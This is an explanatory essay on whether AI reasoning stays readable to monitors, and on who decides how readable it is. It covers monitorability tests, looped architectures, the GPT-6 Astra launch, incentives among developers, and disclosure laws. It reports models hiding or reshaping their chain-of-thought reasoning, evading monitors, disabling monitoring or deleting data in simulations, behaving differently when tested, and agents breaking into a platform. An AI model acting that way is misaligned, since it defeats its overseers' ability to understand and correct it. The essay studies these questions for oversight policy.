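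Opaque serial depth depends on a judgement about what counts as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest making that judgement by checking whether someone who sees only the text can answer questions about the model's reasoning, or by asking what training rewarded. A model that learned to imitate human writing will probably write things people can understand, but this becomes less certain the more developers reward it for correct answers alone. If a model's chain of thought drifted into private shorthand, its opaque serial depth would rise sharply without any change in its architecture. Depth also gives only an upper limit on what a model could do unseen, so finding out what a monitor can learn from the text takes an experiment.

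### What a monitor learns from the text

OpenAI ran such experiments in its December 2025 study, with 13 evaluations covering 24 test environments. They were of three kinds:

- In an intervention test, researchers change something about the model's situation, for example by slipping a hint into a question. The monitor has to tell from the chain of thought whether the change influenced the answer.
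- A process test uses a problem with only a few valid routes to the solution, such as a physics question that requires particular theorems. The monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- In an outcome-property test, the monitor predicts something measurable about the output, such as whether the model's code cheats its way past the checks instead of doing the job.

The main metric, as *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) sets it out, multiplies two rates:

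g-mean² = sensitivity × specificity

Sensitivity is the share of true cases the monitor catches, and specificity is the share of innocent cases it does not flag. A monitor that catches 80 percent of cheating runs and clears 90 percent of honest ones scores 0.72 (0.8 × 0.9). One that flags everything catches every cheating run but clears no honest ones, so it scores 0. Tossing a coin scores 0.25. Process tests have no innocent cases in this sense, and *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), which reuses six of OpenAI's evaluations, reports only sensitivity for them.

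Intervention tests also need to exclude cases where a hint hardly ever changes the model's answers, because a monitor then has almost nothing to detect and the score is mostly noise. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* counts only cases where the intervention altered at least 5 percent of outputs. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of OpenAI's test data and a better filter for this problem, so outsiders can now run many of the tests.

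A monitor with a good score can still raise an unmanageable number of false alarms. Suppose the agency's agent handles 100,000 files and misbehaves on 100 of them. The monitor with a score of 0.72 would catch 80 of those, but it would also flag 9,990 files where the agent did nothing wrong. The agency would need either staff to review the flagged files or a monitor that flags fewer files but misses more misbehavior.

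In almost every setting OpenAI studied, monitors that could read a model's chain of thought did better than those that saw only its actions and outputs. When OpenAI let the monitors reason for longer, their performance improved faster if they could see the chain of thought. This matters for overseers who expect to watch models more capable than their monitors, because they can give the monitors more computing power.

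Most of the leading models in the study were fairly easy to monitor, and those that reasoned at greater length were easier. But monitors did very badly on one test for signs that a model was telling users what they wanted to hear, which a model may be able to do without writing much of its reasoning down. OpenAI warns that its tests may not be realistic and that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so the results may not carry over to real misbehaviour.

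### The monitorability tax

A monitorability tax is what a developer or deployer gives up to keep a language model easy to monitor. To measure it, OpenAI trained a family of models using amounts of computation that varied by a factor of 100 in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. It then trained them all with the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and coding problems, and ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort. This let the researchers compare models of different sizes at settings where they had the same average success on three standard sets of hard problems.

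Small models that reasoned at length were often easier to monitor than large ones. A large model does more computation for each token it writes, so it can do more reasoning without writing it down. A small model has to write more to perform as well, which uses extra computing power.

The size of the tax depends on what the buyer would otherwise have done with that computing power. Suppose the agency is choosing among these options, whose figures are invented:

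| Option | Files handled correctly | Computing power per file | Monitor's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, brief reasoning | 70% | 1 unit | 0.50 |
| Small model, long reasoning | 70% | 3 units | 0.70 |
| Large model, longer reasoning | 74% | 3 units | 0.60 |

The small model uses two more units of computing power per file than the first option and is no less accurate. It is four percentage points less accurate than the third option and uses no more computing power. OpenAI uses the term for both the extra computing power and the lost accuracy. In the second kind of comparison, it found that accepting a slight loss of capability made reasoning much easier to monitor.

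That is encouraging, but OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized model's results were noticeably out of line with the others, possibly by chance. The capability tests resembled the training problems, so a small model that keeps up on competition mathematics might fall further behind on a muddled letter from a claimant. The study also left out waiting time. Taking two minutes instead of 30 seconds would be a problem for a bank deciding whether to block a card payment, though not for a benefits agency processing a file.

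A cheaper option is to question the model afterwards. OpenAI kept the original exchange in place and asked follow-up questions, such as whether the model had done anything "sketchy". Monitors then did better, especially where the model had reasoned only briefly the first time. Most of the improvement came from the new chain of thought that the model wrote before replying. The replies helped less because the models were not forthcoming with the user. OpenAI calls these results preliminary. An agency could limit the extra computing by asking such questions only about files that already looked suspicious.

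### What less readable designs offer

The tax applies when developers choose among existing models. They face a larger decision earlier, when they choose an architecture, because some designs that reduce a model's need to reason in text are also more efficient.

Looping, or running the same layers several times, reduces the memory needed to store a model's weights. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, a technical explainer by the machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka, gives the example of Ouro, a model from TikTok's owner ByteDance. Ouro runs the same 48 blocks of layers four times, so it does the work of 192 blocks while storing the weights of 48. It is no faster than a model with 192 separate blocks, because the computer still has to run all 192 passes, and it needs just as much working memory for earlier tokens.

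The paper on SMELT, a looped model design, tested whether looping is worthwhile overall by comparing looped and ordinary models matched on computing power per token, total size and working memory. As Raschka reports, it estimated that the looped models needed 6.8 to 18 percent less training compute to predict text equally well. A developer that refused to loop would therefore need about 7 to 22 percent more. That is a lot of money for a company training a frontier model, though modest compared with the cost of some other forms of transparency. SMELT runs only the middle half of its blocks twice, so its opaque serial depth is perhaps one and a half times what it would be without the loop.

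Looping is also awkward for overseers because it helps with the problems for which a standard transformer would have to write its reasoning down. In another experiment that Raschka describes, repeating layers hardly changed how many facts a model could store, but it improved the model's performance on mathematics problems with several steps.

Raschka nevertheless doubts that looping does much to hide reasoning. A looped model still writes a chain of thought, and a shorter one may only mean that the model made fewer mistakes and backtracked less. Among ordinary models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80 percent more tokens than the larger GPT-5.6 Sol at similar performance, and Raschka sees no strong concern that using fewer tokens makes Sol much harder to interpret. He also cites a test of a small model that passed unreadable numbers from one token to the next. Its reasoning on mathematics problems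 became shorter with no loss of accuracy, but the effect disappeared after further training to follow instructions.

A monitor can use only what a model writes, and OpenAI found that models with longer chains of thought were easier to monitor. A model that writes less because it has become more competent still gives its overseer less to read, although Raschka is right that brevity isn't concealment.

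Developers can instead try to make a model's internal numbers readable, which would remove the dependence on text, but so far this is far more expensive. In 2025, OpenAI researchers trained "weight-sparse transformers", in which nearly all the connections between parts of the network are set to zero. This let them trace the whole mechanism a model used for a simple task, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a piece of text in a computer program. But these models needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of the same ability, and all of them were tiny by current standards. A hospital might pay 20 percent more for a system its staff could oversee, but it would not pay 100 times more, which is a large part of why overseers rely so heavily on the chain of thought.

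### Why monitorability is falling

A developer's models may become harder to monitor even if it never changes their architecture. The November 2026 study by Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI used two proxies for monitorability: how much a model can do without written reasoning, and how well it can control what its chain of thought contains, which researchers call controllability. A model with the first ability can leave its reasoning out, and one with the second might be able to disguise it. Besides the effects described earlier, the study found that training on model-written text could increase controllability.

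The link between better pretraining and reasoning without text is the hardest of these to do anything about. Developers judge pretraining partly by perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, the blogger draganover (2026) collected evidence that models with lower perplexity consistently do better without a chain of thought, and called on all the leading laboratories to publish the relationship for their own models. If the link is causal, part of keeping reasoning readable would be accepting a model that is worse at predicting text, which is the ability pretraining is meant to improve. A commercial developer is unlikely to accept that for long if its competitors don't.

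In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) predicted that the foundations of oversight would erode, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December, reports that several of them have. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model the institute had tested before could solve only problems that would take about six minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty, but the increase is nearly sevenfold, so it would still be large even if the estimates were well off.

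Greater depth probably can't account for an increase of that size. During the dispute over whether Astra is a looped model, Pachocki said that OpenAI's current models were within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth, and that monitorability was declining for reasons unrelated to architecture. If he is right, models have learned to do much more with about the same number of steps, and a limit on opaque serial depth would not have prevented the increase.

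Models have become better at controlling their reasoning, though from a low starting point. In OpenAI's March 2026 tests, 13 reasoning models followed instructions about their chains of thought between 0.1 and 15.4 percent of the time. Often a model noted in its reasoning that it was breaking the instruction and kept breaking it. By December, according to 凤凰网科技, the institute found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out something they had been told not to mention, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. The institute tested this only with explicit instructions and has no figures on how often models in ordinary use leave things out without being told to.

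It is also unclear how much controllability matters. *The First Few Tokens Matter* compared it with monitorability across 12 models and found that the relationship varied with the type of instruction and the type of test. So a model that can avoid certain words when told to doesn't necessarily hide what a monitor is looking for. This may help to reconcile OpenAI's two studies. In December 2025 the company found that monitorability rose at first and then changed little in two of its large reinforcement learning runs. Eleven months later it found that reinforcement learning could increase controllability. These findings can both be true if models gain the ability to control their reasoning well before they use it to hide anything.

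Some training mistakes have also done less damage than researchers feared. Developers generally try not to reward or punish a model for the contents of its chain of thought, since that could teach it to write whatever looks good. OpenAI accidentally did reward or punish several models this way, investigated, and concluded that the effects were unlikely to be substantial. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* broadly agreed, and its author wrote that the evidence removed 80 percent of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about deploying those models.

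Even so, direct evidence of a decline is growing. Raschka notes that OpenAI's safety documentation for Astra reports somewhat lower monitorability than for its predecessor, mostly where chains of thought were shorter and less informative. In the institute's tests, recent models also got past monitors more often than earlier ones. The institute still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

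### Training models to write more informative reasoning

Developers may be able to reverse it deliberately. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage at the end of training that rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its own output. They define "informative" by mutual information, which in its simplest form is

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

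Here C is the chain of thought, Y is the output and H is uncertainty, measured in bits. H(Y) is a reader's uncertainty about the output before she reads the reasoning, and H(Y | C) is her uncertainty afterward. Suppose an agent approves half of all claims and refuses the other half, so a reader starts with one bit of uncertainty. If the reasoning lets her predict each decision with 90 percent confidence, about 0.47 bits remain, and the reasoning has supplied about 0.53 bits. If the reasoning would fit either decision, it has supplied no information about the output.

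The method doesn't need a monitor or examples that people have labelled as good or bad. It therefore avoids the risk that a model rewarded for satisfying a particular monitor will learn to fool that monitor.

Bakker, Anwar and their co-authors tested the method on three models whose chains of thought researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor. One had learned to compress its reasoning, one had learned to hide things from a monitor, and one had been trained on artificial documents that made its reasoning less revealing. The method made all three easier to monitor. In models that nobody had tampered with, it also helped monitors predict unsafe responses and made the chain of thought more relevant to the final answer.

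These are the most hopeful results so far, but a chain of thought can predict an output perfectly without giving the real reason for it, which matters to anyone contesting a decision. An agent might write "this claim should be refused because the March receipt is missing" and then refuse the claim, even though it would have accepted the same file from a claimant with a different surname. Its reasoning would still be informative in the mathematical sense, because it predicted the refusal. Researchers can look for this with an intervention test, in which they change the surname and check whether the reasoning mentions it.

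Training of this kind also changes what a model tends to write, but not what it can do without writing. A standard transformer with three layers has to write out some intermediate steps to solve a ten-step problem. A model that can do all ten steps internally writes them out only because it was trained to, and later training could undo that. An overseer would have to keep testing such a model, including after each update, to know whether its chain of thought was still worth reading.

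## What happens when developers set the level?

In practice, the company that trains a language model decides how much of the model's reasoning people can read. One good reason to leave the decision with the developer is that it knows the model's design, which outsiders usually don't. A benefits agency that buys an agent can't tell whether the model has 60 layers or 15 layers that it runs four times.

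The developer can also act before training begins. In a paper on measuring opaque serial depth, Redwood Research points out that anyone who knows the architecture, training recipe and planned settings can work out the depth in advance. A developer who rejects a design at that stage loses some research time, rather than the whole training run of a frontier model.

OpenAI has made at least one such choice without a regulator's prompting. In *An Alien Mind*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), recalls that the company hid the chain of thought in o1-preview, its first reasoning model, mainly to avoid pressure to supervise the text. If customers could read every muddled or tactless passage, the company would be tempted to train those passages away, which would make the text less reliable. OpenAI also wanted to stop others from training their own models on it. The Frontier Model Forum declines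 to recommend publishing chains of thought for a similar reason. Hiding the chain of thought kept it readable for OpenAI's own staff, but a caseworker can't use reasoning that customers aren't shown.

Developers can also change course faster than a legislature. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI tightened its controls on training and testing. It later paused internal work with its newest models wherever that work didn't meet the new safeguards. But a developer can reduce transparency just as quickly, and outsiders may not find out. Both possibilities were at issue when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

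### The GPT-6 Astra episode

On September 1, two days before the launch, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved the model's performance but would make it reveal less of its thinking. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) says the story relied on an anonymous source familiar with Astra's development. The source called the technique "recurrent depth", another name for looping a model's layers. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, responded that if the report was true, it might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

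Pachocki replied within hours that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. He said he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He did not deny that Astra was looped. When Hashim's publication asked for more detail, OpenAI referred it to Pachocki's post.

If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra still has to write down much of its longer reasoning. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a forum post from the next day, presented this as reassuring. Its author guessed that Astra runs its layers three or four times, and saw no reason why 32 layers run twice should be harder to monitor than 64 layers run once.

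Greenblatt welcomed the disclosure but pointed out that it described only the current setting. Astra might have a "dial" that OpenAI had set low and could easily turn up. Suppose, with invented figures, that GPT-4 has a depth of 100 and that Astra reaches 200 by running a block of layers with a depth of 50 four times. Pachocki's statement would be true. If OpenAI later ran the same block 16 times, the depth would be 800, and the company wouldn't have needed a new architecture. Greenblatt wanted to know:

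- whether OpenAI could readily deploy Astra at a much greater depth, perhaps after a little extra training, and get better performance
- whether Astra was unusually good at reasoning that never appears in its chain of thought, or at getting past a monitor that reads it
- whether the design made it natural to increase the depth a great deal in a future training run.

Work on other looped models gives mixed results on whether a model can run more loops than it was trained with. Huginn, an academic model trained with up to 32 loops, ran successfully with 64. Other researchers found that performance became unpredictable beyond the number used in training. Loopie, the largest looped model in the forum post's survey of the literature, uses only two. That survey deserves some caution, since its author had Anthropic's Claude Fable write it and had not read most of the papers. It suggests that more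 loops are not always better, which would reduce the temptation to add them.

A factor of two may not be very reassuring. The post cites an estimate, from research its author worked on, that a model needs only 1.3 times as many layers to double the length of the problems it can solve without writing anything down. On that estimate, twice the layers would let a model solve problems about six times as long. If loops worked as well as separate layers, greater depth could explain much of Astra's improvement at mathematics without writing anything down. The author expects loops to add less than that and has little confidence in the exact figure. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, raised a more basic objection, which was that experts in circuit complexity had told him a limit on depth is useful only if it is very low.

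OpenAI released Astra on September 3. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) listed reduced monitorability among the seven most important things to know about the launch, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the longer safety document, called the decrease "substantial". The system card largely answered Greenblatt's question about unwritten reasoning. Astra could do far more without a chain of thought than earlier models could. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggested that the length of the problems it could solve this way had grown about tenfold, a somewhat larger increase than the institute's December figures imply.

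Astra was also much better than earlier models at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought. OpenAI gave models instructions about their chains of thought, such as avoiding certain words, and compared chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens. Astra complied 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5. In one case, OpenAI told Astra to think about anything except the question, which was about a government official's nickname. Astra's chain of thought described sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by the window, but it still answered correctly.

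Astra was less monitorable mostly because its chains of thought were shorter, and some were empty. When OpenAI compared chains of equal length, the gap largely closed on most tests, but not on a few. In one set of health questions, a change the testers made to the question shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave plausible reasons that looked independent of the change, so a doctor reading it would have missed the real influence. Astra's final answers acknowledged the influence more often than Sol's did, so some of the evidence on that test was in the answer instead of the reasoning. Astra sometimes succeeded in evading its monitors when OpenAI instructed it to.

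In September, OpenAI said it was "quite confident" that architectural changes didn't explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought, and one of its researchers, Tomek Korbak, attributed the fall in monitorability to smarter models, as Gizmodo reported. In November, Pachocki and colleagues found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without text. The two findings are compatible because controlling a chain of thought and reasoning without text are different abilities, but OpenAI's statement leaves open whether Astra's architecture contributed to its unwritten reasoning.

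The system card's section on data and training doesn't describe the architecture either. In December, three months after the launch, draganover still described Astra as "reportedly" a looped transformer. Outsiders apparently couldn't confirm that Astra had loops, let alone determine whether OpenAI could add more.

### Why OpenAI released it anyway

OpenAI released Astra, a less monitorable model, mainly because it judged Astra to be better behaved. In a simulation, it had Astra and Sol each complete the next step of 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff's past work. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as disabling a monitoring system or deleting data without permission, 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all outside use in which Astra operates tools, and said this required significant computing power.

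Giving up some transparency for better behaviour could be sensible, because a monitor matters less when there is less misbehaviour to catch. But OpenAI needed monitoring to measure the behaviour. In separate tests, monitors that could see both the reasoning and the actions generally did worse on Astra than on Sol, so flags could have fallen partly because the monitor missed more misbehaviour. This probably doesn't explain most of the fall, because misbehaviour such as deleting a database is usually visible in an agent's commands.

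A model may also behave better when it suspects it is being tested. Astra's reasoning showed such suspicion in 9.6 percent of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol. OpenAI excluded those cases and still found about 57 percent fewer serious flags for Astra. But it could exclude only cases in which a model had written down its suspicion, and Astra writes less down. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41 percent of samples at one high setting and 51 percent at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it observed were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

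OpenAI also promised not to accept further losses of monitorability "beyond a limit" unless it found new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations, but it did not say what the limit was. So a bank deciding whether to rely on OpenAI's monitoring can't tell how close Astra is to the limit, or whether the next model has crossed it.

Three days after the launch, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring was "progressively diminishing". He attributed this partly to better pretraining and models' growing control over their reasoning, and partly to how people use the models. An agent's reasoning is now mixed with its messages to people, other AI systems and tools. A developer has to supervise many of those messages, for example to stop an agent from misleading a customer, and it is getting harder to do so without also shaping the reasoning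 around them.

Pachocki called for "widely mandated safety bars" that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce, and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until such standards exist. His position is notable evidence against leaving the decision to developers because he is the chief scientist of a leading one, though a company can have commercial reasons for wanting a rule that also binds its rivals.

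### The competition problem

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) describes this as a coordination problem. Developers might all be better off if they all kept readable reasoning, yet each might abandon it for fear that a competitor will do so first. An example with two companies and invented payoffs shows how this can happen. The payoffs combine everything that matters to a company, including sales, running costs and the value of being able to catch its own models' mistakes.

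| | B keeps readable reasoning | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps readable reasoning** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 6, B gets 12 |
| **A drops it** | A gets 12, B gets 6 | A gets 8, B gets 8 |

If only one of two competing companies drops readable reasoning, it can offer a better or cheaper model and take the other's customers. If both drop it, neither gains customers from the other, and both lose a way to find out what their models are doing.

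Company A gets 2 more by dropping readable reasoning, whatever company B does. If B keeps it, A gets 12 by dropping it and 10 by keeping it. If B drops it, A gets 8 by dropping it and 6 by keeping it. B faces the same payoffs, so both drop it and get 8 each, although each would get 10 if both kept it.

Now suppose a company loses 3 whenever it drops readable reasoning, perhaps through a fine or lost government contracts. A company that drops it alone now gets 9 instead of 12, and if both drop it, each gets 5 instead of 8. A company that keeps it gets 10 if the other does too and 6 if the other drops it, which is 1 more than it would get by dropping it in either case. Both companies therefore keep readable reasoning, and neither incurs the penalty.

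Any penalty above 2 would work, provided the companies are sure to face it. If someone detects a company's choice only with probability q, the expected penalty is 3q, and keeping readable reasoning pays only if

3q > 2, so q > 2/3

With a 50 percent chance of detection, the expected penalty is 1.5 and both companies drop it again. This is a reason to build ways of checking a model's design before setting fines, since outsiders could not see the design in Astra's case.

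Companies also make this choice repeatedly, which can help even without a fine. Suppose each keeps readable reasoning for as long as the other does, and drops it for good once the other has dropped it. Let δ be how much a company values next year's payoff relative to this year's. Keeping readable reasoning is at least as good as dropping it if

10 + 10δ + 10δ² + … ≥ 12 + 8δ + 8δ² + …

which works out as δ ≥ 1/2. The company gives up an extra 2 this year to avoid losing 2 in every later year. A firm that expects the race to be decided within a year or two might not care enough about later years for this to work.

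Such an arrangement also depends on each company knowing what the other has done. A false rumour that one company has dropped readable reasoning could lead the other to drop it too, which is presumably why Pachocki worried about "confused reporting". Verified information about each model's design would make this mistake less likely.

The table may exaggerate how much a developer gains by dropping readable reasoning. Pachocki expects a lack of confidence in monitoring to increasingly hold back AI progress, so a company that can't follow its models' reasoning may also find it harder to improve them. The Information also reported that OpenAI was limiting its use of looping to keep the chain of thought legible. But there are more than two companies, and looping is publicly known. Raschka points out that the developer of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model, had already adopted looping, running a stack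 of 22 layers twice.

IAPS argues that the right remedy depends on the size of the monitorability tax relative to the benefit to society. In the example, the tax is the 2 points a company gives up by keeping readable reasoning. If it were only 0.5, the embarrassment of breaking a public promise might deter a company from dropping readable reasoning, and a voluntary agreement could hold. At 2, the companies may need a law with a penalty. If A and B are in different countries and only A's country has such a law, A keeps readable reasoning and gets 6 while B drops it and gets 12. A's government would then be under pressure to repeal the law unless it could reach an agreement with B's.

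Looping is estimated to save less than a fifth of training compute, which suggests that companies could agree to forgo it. Nobody knows how much compute designs that reason mostly without text would save. If the saving were several times larger, companies that had kept a promise not to use looping might not keep a similar promise about these designs.

The payoffs also cover only the two companies. If both got 11 by dropping readable reasoning, they would have no reason to agree to keep it, but a claimant could still lose benefits because nobody could follow an agent's reasoning. The argument for a rule would then rest on harm to other people, and the developers couldn't be expected to make that argument themselves.

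### What developers have promised

In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, recommended a set of norms that is the closest thing to a voluntary agreement. It said developers should create and publish tests of monitorability. "All else equal", they should also avoid training chains of thought to "look nice" and prefer architectures that need a written chain of thought for long reasoning. The Forum recommends favoring such architectures only until other methods of inspecting a model provide similar insight.

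The Forum adds that other considerations may override several of its recommendations. Even without that exception, "all else equal" leaves developers a lot of discretion. Read literally, the norm applies only to choices between designs that are otherwise equally good, and a company considers looping because the looped model is better for the money.

The Forum goes further in one example, where a developer might reject a change that would slightly increase capability but make the chain of thought much less legible. Few people would object to that, but the norms give no guidance on the harder case of a change that makes the model much more capable and the chain of thought somewhat less legible. The norms also set no maximum depth, so Astra may well comply with them. Astra is at most twice as deep as GPT-4, so it still needs a chain of thought for long problems.

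Developers' record on publishing tests is uneven. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, audited whether Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclose four indicators. These are whether the chain of thought reads naturally, whether it is faithful to what the model is doing, how well monitors detect misbehaviour, and how much the chain of thought helps them. No company reported all four, but each indicator had been reported by at least one company. So every indicator is feasible to publish, and a company can't easily excuse omitting one on technical grounds.

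The paper also argues that developers should let outsiders read chains of thought. For example, Apollo, an outside evaluator, had three days to test OpenAI's Astra and could see its chain of thought for two of them. Apollo had never had access to the chain of thought of Sol, Astra's immediate predecessor. Unlike OpenAI, it therefore could not compare the two models' awareness of being tested, and had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5 instead.

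A week after the Astra launch, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) described a fuller form of disclosure, in which companies would regularly publish the opaque serial depth of their models and an outside body would verify the figures. That body might not have to see the architecture, because it could interview employees, who would also have a way to report false claims to it. This would protect trade secrets better than publishing the design, but it would depend on employees being willing to speak up.

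The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including prototypes that the company never intends to sell. Redwood wants prototypes included partly because early in research, a company can more easily abandon a design that is hard to monitor. A system card published on launch day comes too late to inform that decision.

Redwood suggests expressing a model's depth as a multiple of the depth of a model with public weights, calculating both the same way. Pachocki described Astra's depth as "within a factor of two of GPT-4", but OpenAI has never published GPT-4's architecture, so readers can't convert the comparison into a number. If he had compared Astra with one of Google's open Gemma models, anyone could have worked out roughly what depth he was claiming.

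Depth alone wouldn't answer Greenblatt's questions. Redwood also wants companies to test how much a model can reason without showing it, including after training it to do so. Outside experts would see the full results and run their own experiments, perhaps every six months. Each company would publish a policy on architectures that allow more hidden reasoning, explaining how it identifies them, what evidence would persuade it that one was safe to use, and how it weighs performance against monitorability. Redwood would also like to know roughly what share of research computing power and staff goes into such designs.

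Under this proposal, the developer would still choose the level. But its customers could compare it with other developers, and a regulator could see whether the whole industry was moving in one direction. If OpenAI had already published such a policy, readers of the Astra system card would know what the company meant by "a limit".

### What frontier-model laws require

Lawmakers have begun to make some disclosure compulsory. In the EU, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can follow a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak and colleagues asked developers to evaluate monitorability and report the results. According to Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), developers who follow the code file these results with the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models.

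The filing, called a Model Report, outlines the model's architecture and explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable and what could change that judgement. A company that relies on reading chains of thought would have good reason to list a loss of monitorability among those possible changes. The AI Office may therefore learn things about a model's design that the model's buyers can't. But the code leaves each company to write its own criteria for acceptable risk and sets no minimum level of monitorability.

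California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. Developers must also report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A developer that can no longer follow its model's reasoning may not notice such an incident and so would not report it.

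SB 53 doesn't specify how monitorable a model must be either, but it lets the state fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. If OpenAI's framework included a numerical limit on lost monitorability, California could enforce it. A cautious company can use this to make its promise credible, but the risk of a fine also gives less cautious companies a reason to keep their promises vague. A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

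New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires published frameworks and shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits starting in 2028. Audits would help with the detection problem in the payoff example, because a company is less likely to break a commitment secretly if someone checks every year. But an auditor needs a standard to check against, and the only one available for monitorability may be the developer's own.

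A bill in the US House of Representatives would give the federal government a more direct power. Whitford (2026), in *AI transparency bill introduced in US House with narrowed preemption*, reports that the bill, introduced on July 23, would require transparency and third-party audits from frontier developers and let the Department of Commerce suspend a model's deployment by emergency order. The department could do this even if the developer's own framework allowed the deployment. But a suspension comes after the developer has chosen an architecture and paid for the training. A developer planning its next model would have to guess what level of monitorability the department expected, unless the department announced it in advance.

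## What can deployers and public buyers demand?

A deployer such as a benefits agency knows things that a developer can't, such as how many minutes its caseworkers have for each file and what happens to a family whose rent support stops by mistake. It can also test whether a readable program helps its own caseworkers catch errors, which a developer with thousands of customers could hardly do for each customer. The agency might sensibly accept an unreadable program for sorting its post, where a mistake delays a letter by a day, but refuse one for choosing whom to investigate.

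Deployers can learn a good deal about a system without following its mathematics. In the essay *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* (June 2026), Cofone, a law professor at Oxford, suggests that buyers start by asking what the system optimises for. A model may predict what a patient's care will cost rather than how much care she needs. If poorer patients see doctors less often when they are ill, it will rate them as healthier than they are. Buyers should then ask how often the system is wrong, for which groups, and how the vendor tested it. Cofone argues that a buyer could settle some of these design choices in the contract instead of leaving them to the vendor.

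Vendors often reply that the information is secret. One common reason they give is that people would game the system if they knew how it worked. Cofone points out that this is a danger only if people can easily change the facts the system uses and don't deserve a better result afterwards. Someone who learns that a lender looks at payment history and starts paying her bills on time has become a better risk. The other common reason is trade secrecy, which may justify withholding source code but doesn't explain why a vendor can't release its error rates.

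A caseworker can't tell from error rates whether the system has failed in the case she is handling. If she can't check because the developer didn't design the system to show its reasons, the agency can buy a different system, build its own as Amsterdam did, or go without one.

### Summaries in place of reasoning

Customers often can't see a language model's full chain of thought. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, a post by the newsletter Asimov Addendum, describes what companies showed them in 2025. OpenAI provided a summary of the reasoning from o3, then a leading reasoning model. Developers who built products on its earlier o1 model had paid for every reasoning token without receiving even a summary. Anthropic showed the full text, as did the Chinese company DeepSeek with its R1 model. DeepSeek's disclosure put pressure on Western companies to do the same.

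The pressure didn't last. By the middle of 2025, Anthropic and Google were also giving most customers summaries of their newest models' reasoning.

A summary can leave out the sentence that matters. Suppose an agent working on a benefits claim writes that the rent figure is illegible, that it will assume 900, and that the claim therefore qualifies. A summary might read "checked the rent evidence and confirmed eligibility". Nothing in it is plainly false, but a caseworker who saw the original would have called to check the rent.

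The losses also compound. Suppose an agent's chain of thought reveals 80 percent of its serious errors, and the summary keeps the revealing passage in three cases out of four. Someone reading only the summaries can then catch at most 60 percent of the errors (0.8 × 0.75), and can't tell that the figure isn't 80 percent. When Asimov Addendum published its post, no tools existed for checking how faithful the summaries were.

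The post recommends giving full reasoning to businesses that use AI in critical applications. OpenAI's worry about pressure to tidy up the text applies here too, though showing it to a few buyers under a confidentiality agreement would probably create less pressure than showing it to everyone. A buyer could also have the developer run a monitor over the original text and report what it flagged, but the buyer would then be relying on the developer's monitor.

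An open-weight model is one whose internal numbers anyone can download. An organisation that runs such a model on its own computers can read the chain of thought without asking permission. It can also study the model's internal workings, which customers of a closed model can't do. However, it has to maintain the system and may have to accept a weaker model. Deployers therefore have some control over the transparency level, but how much depends on what they can afford to run themselves.

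### When the deployer gains from errors

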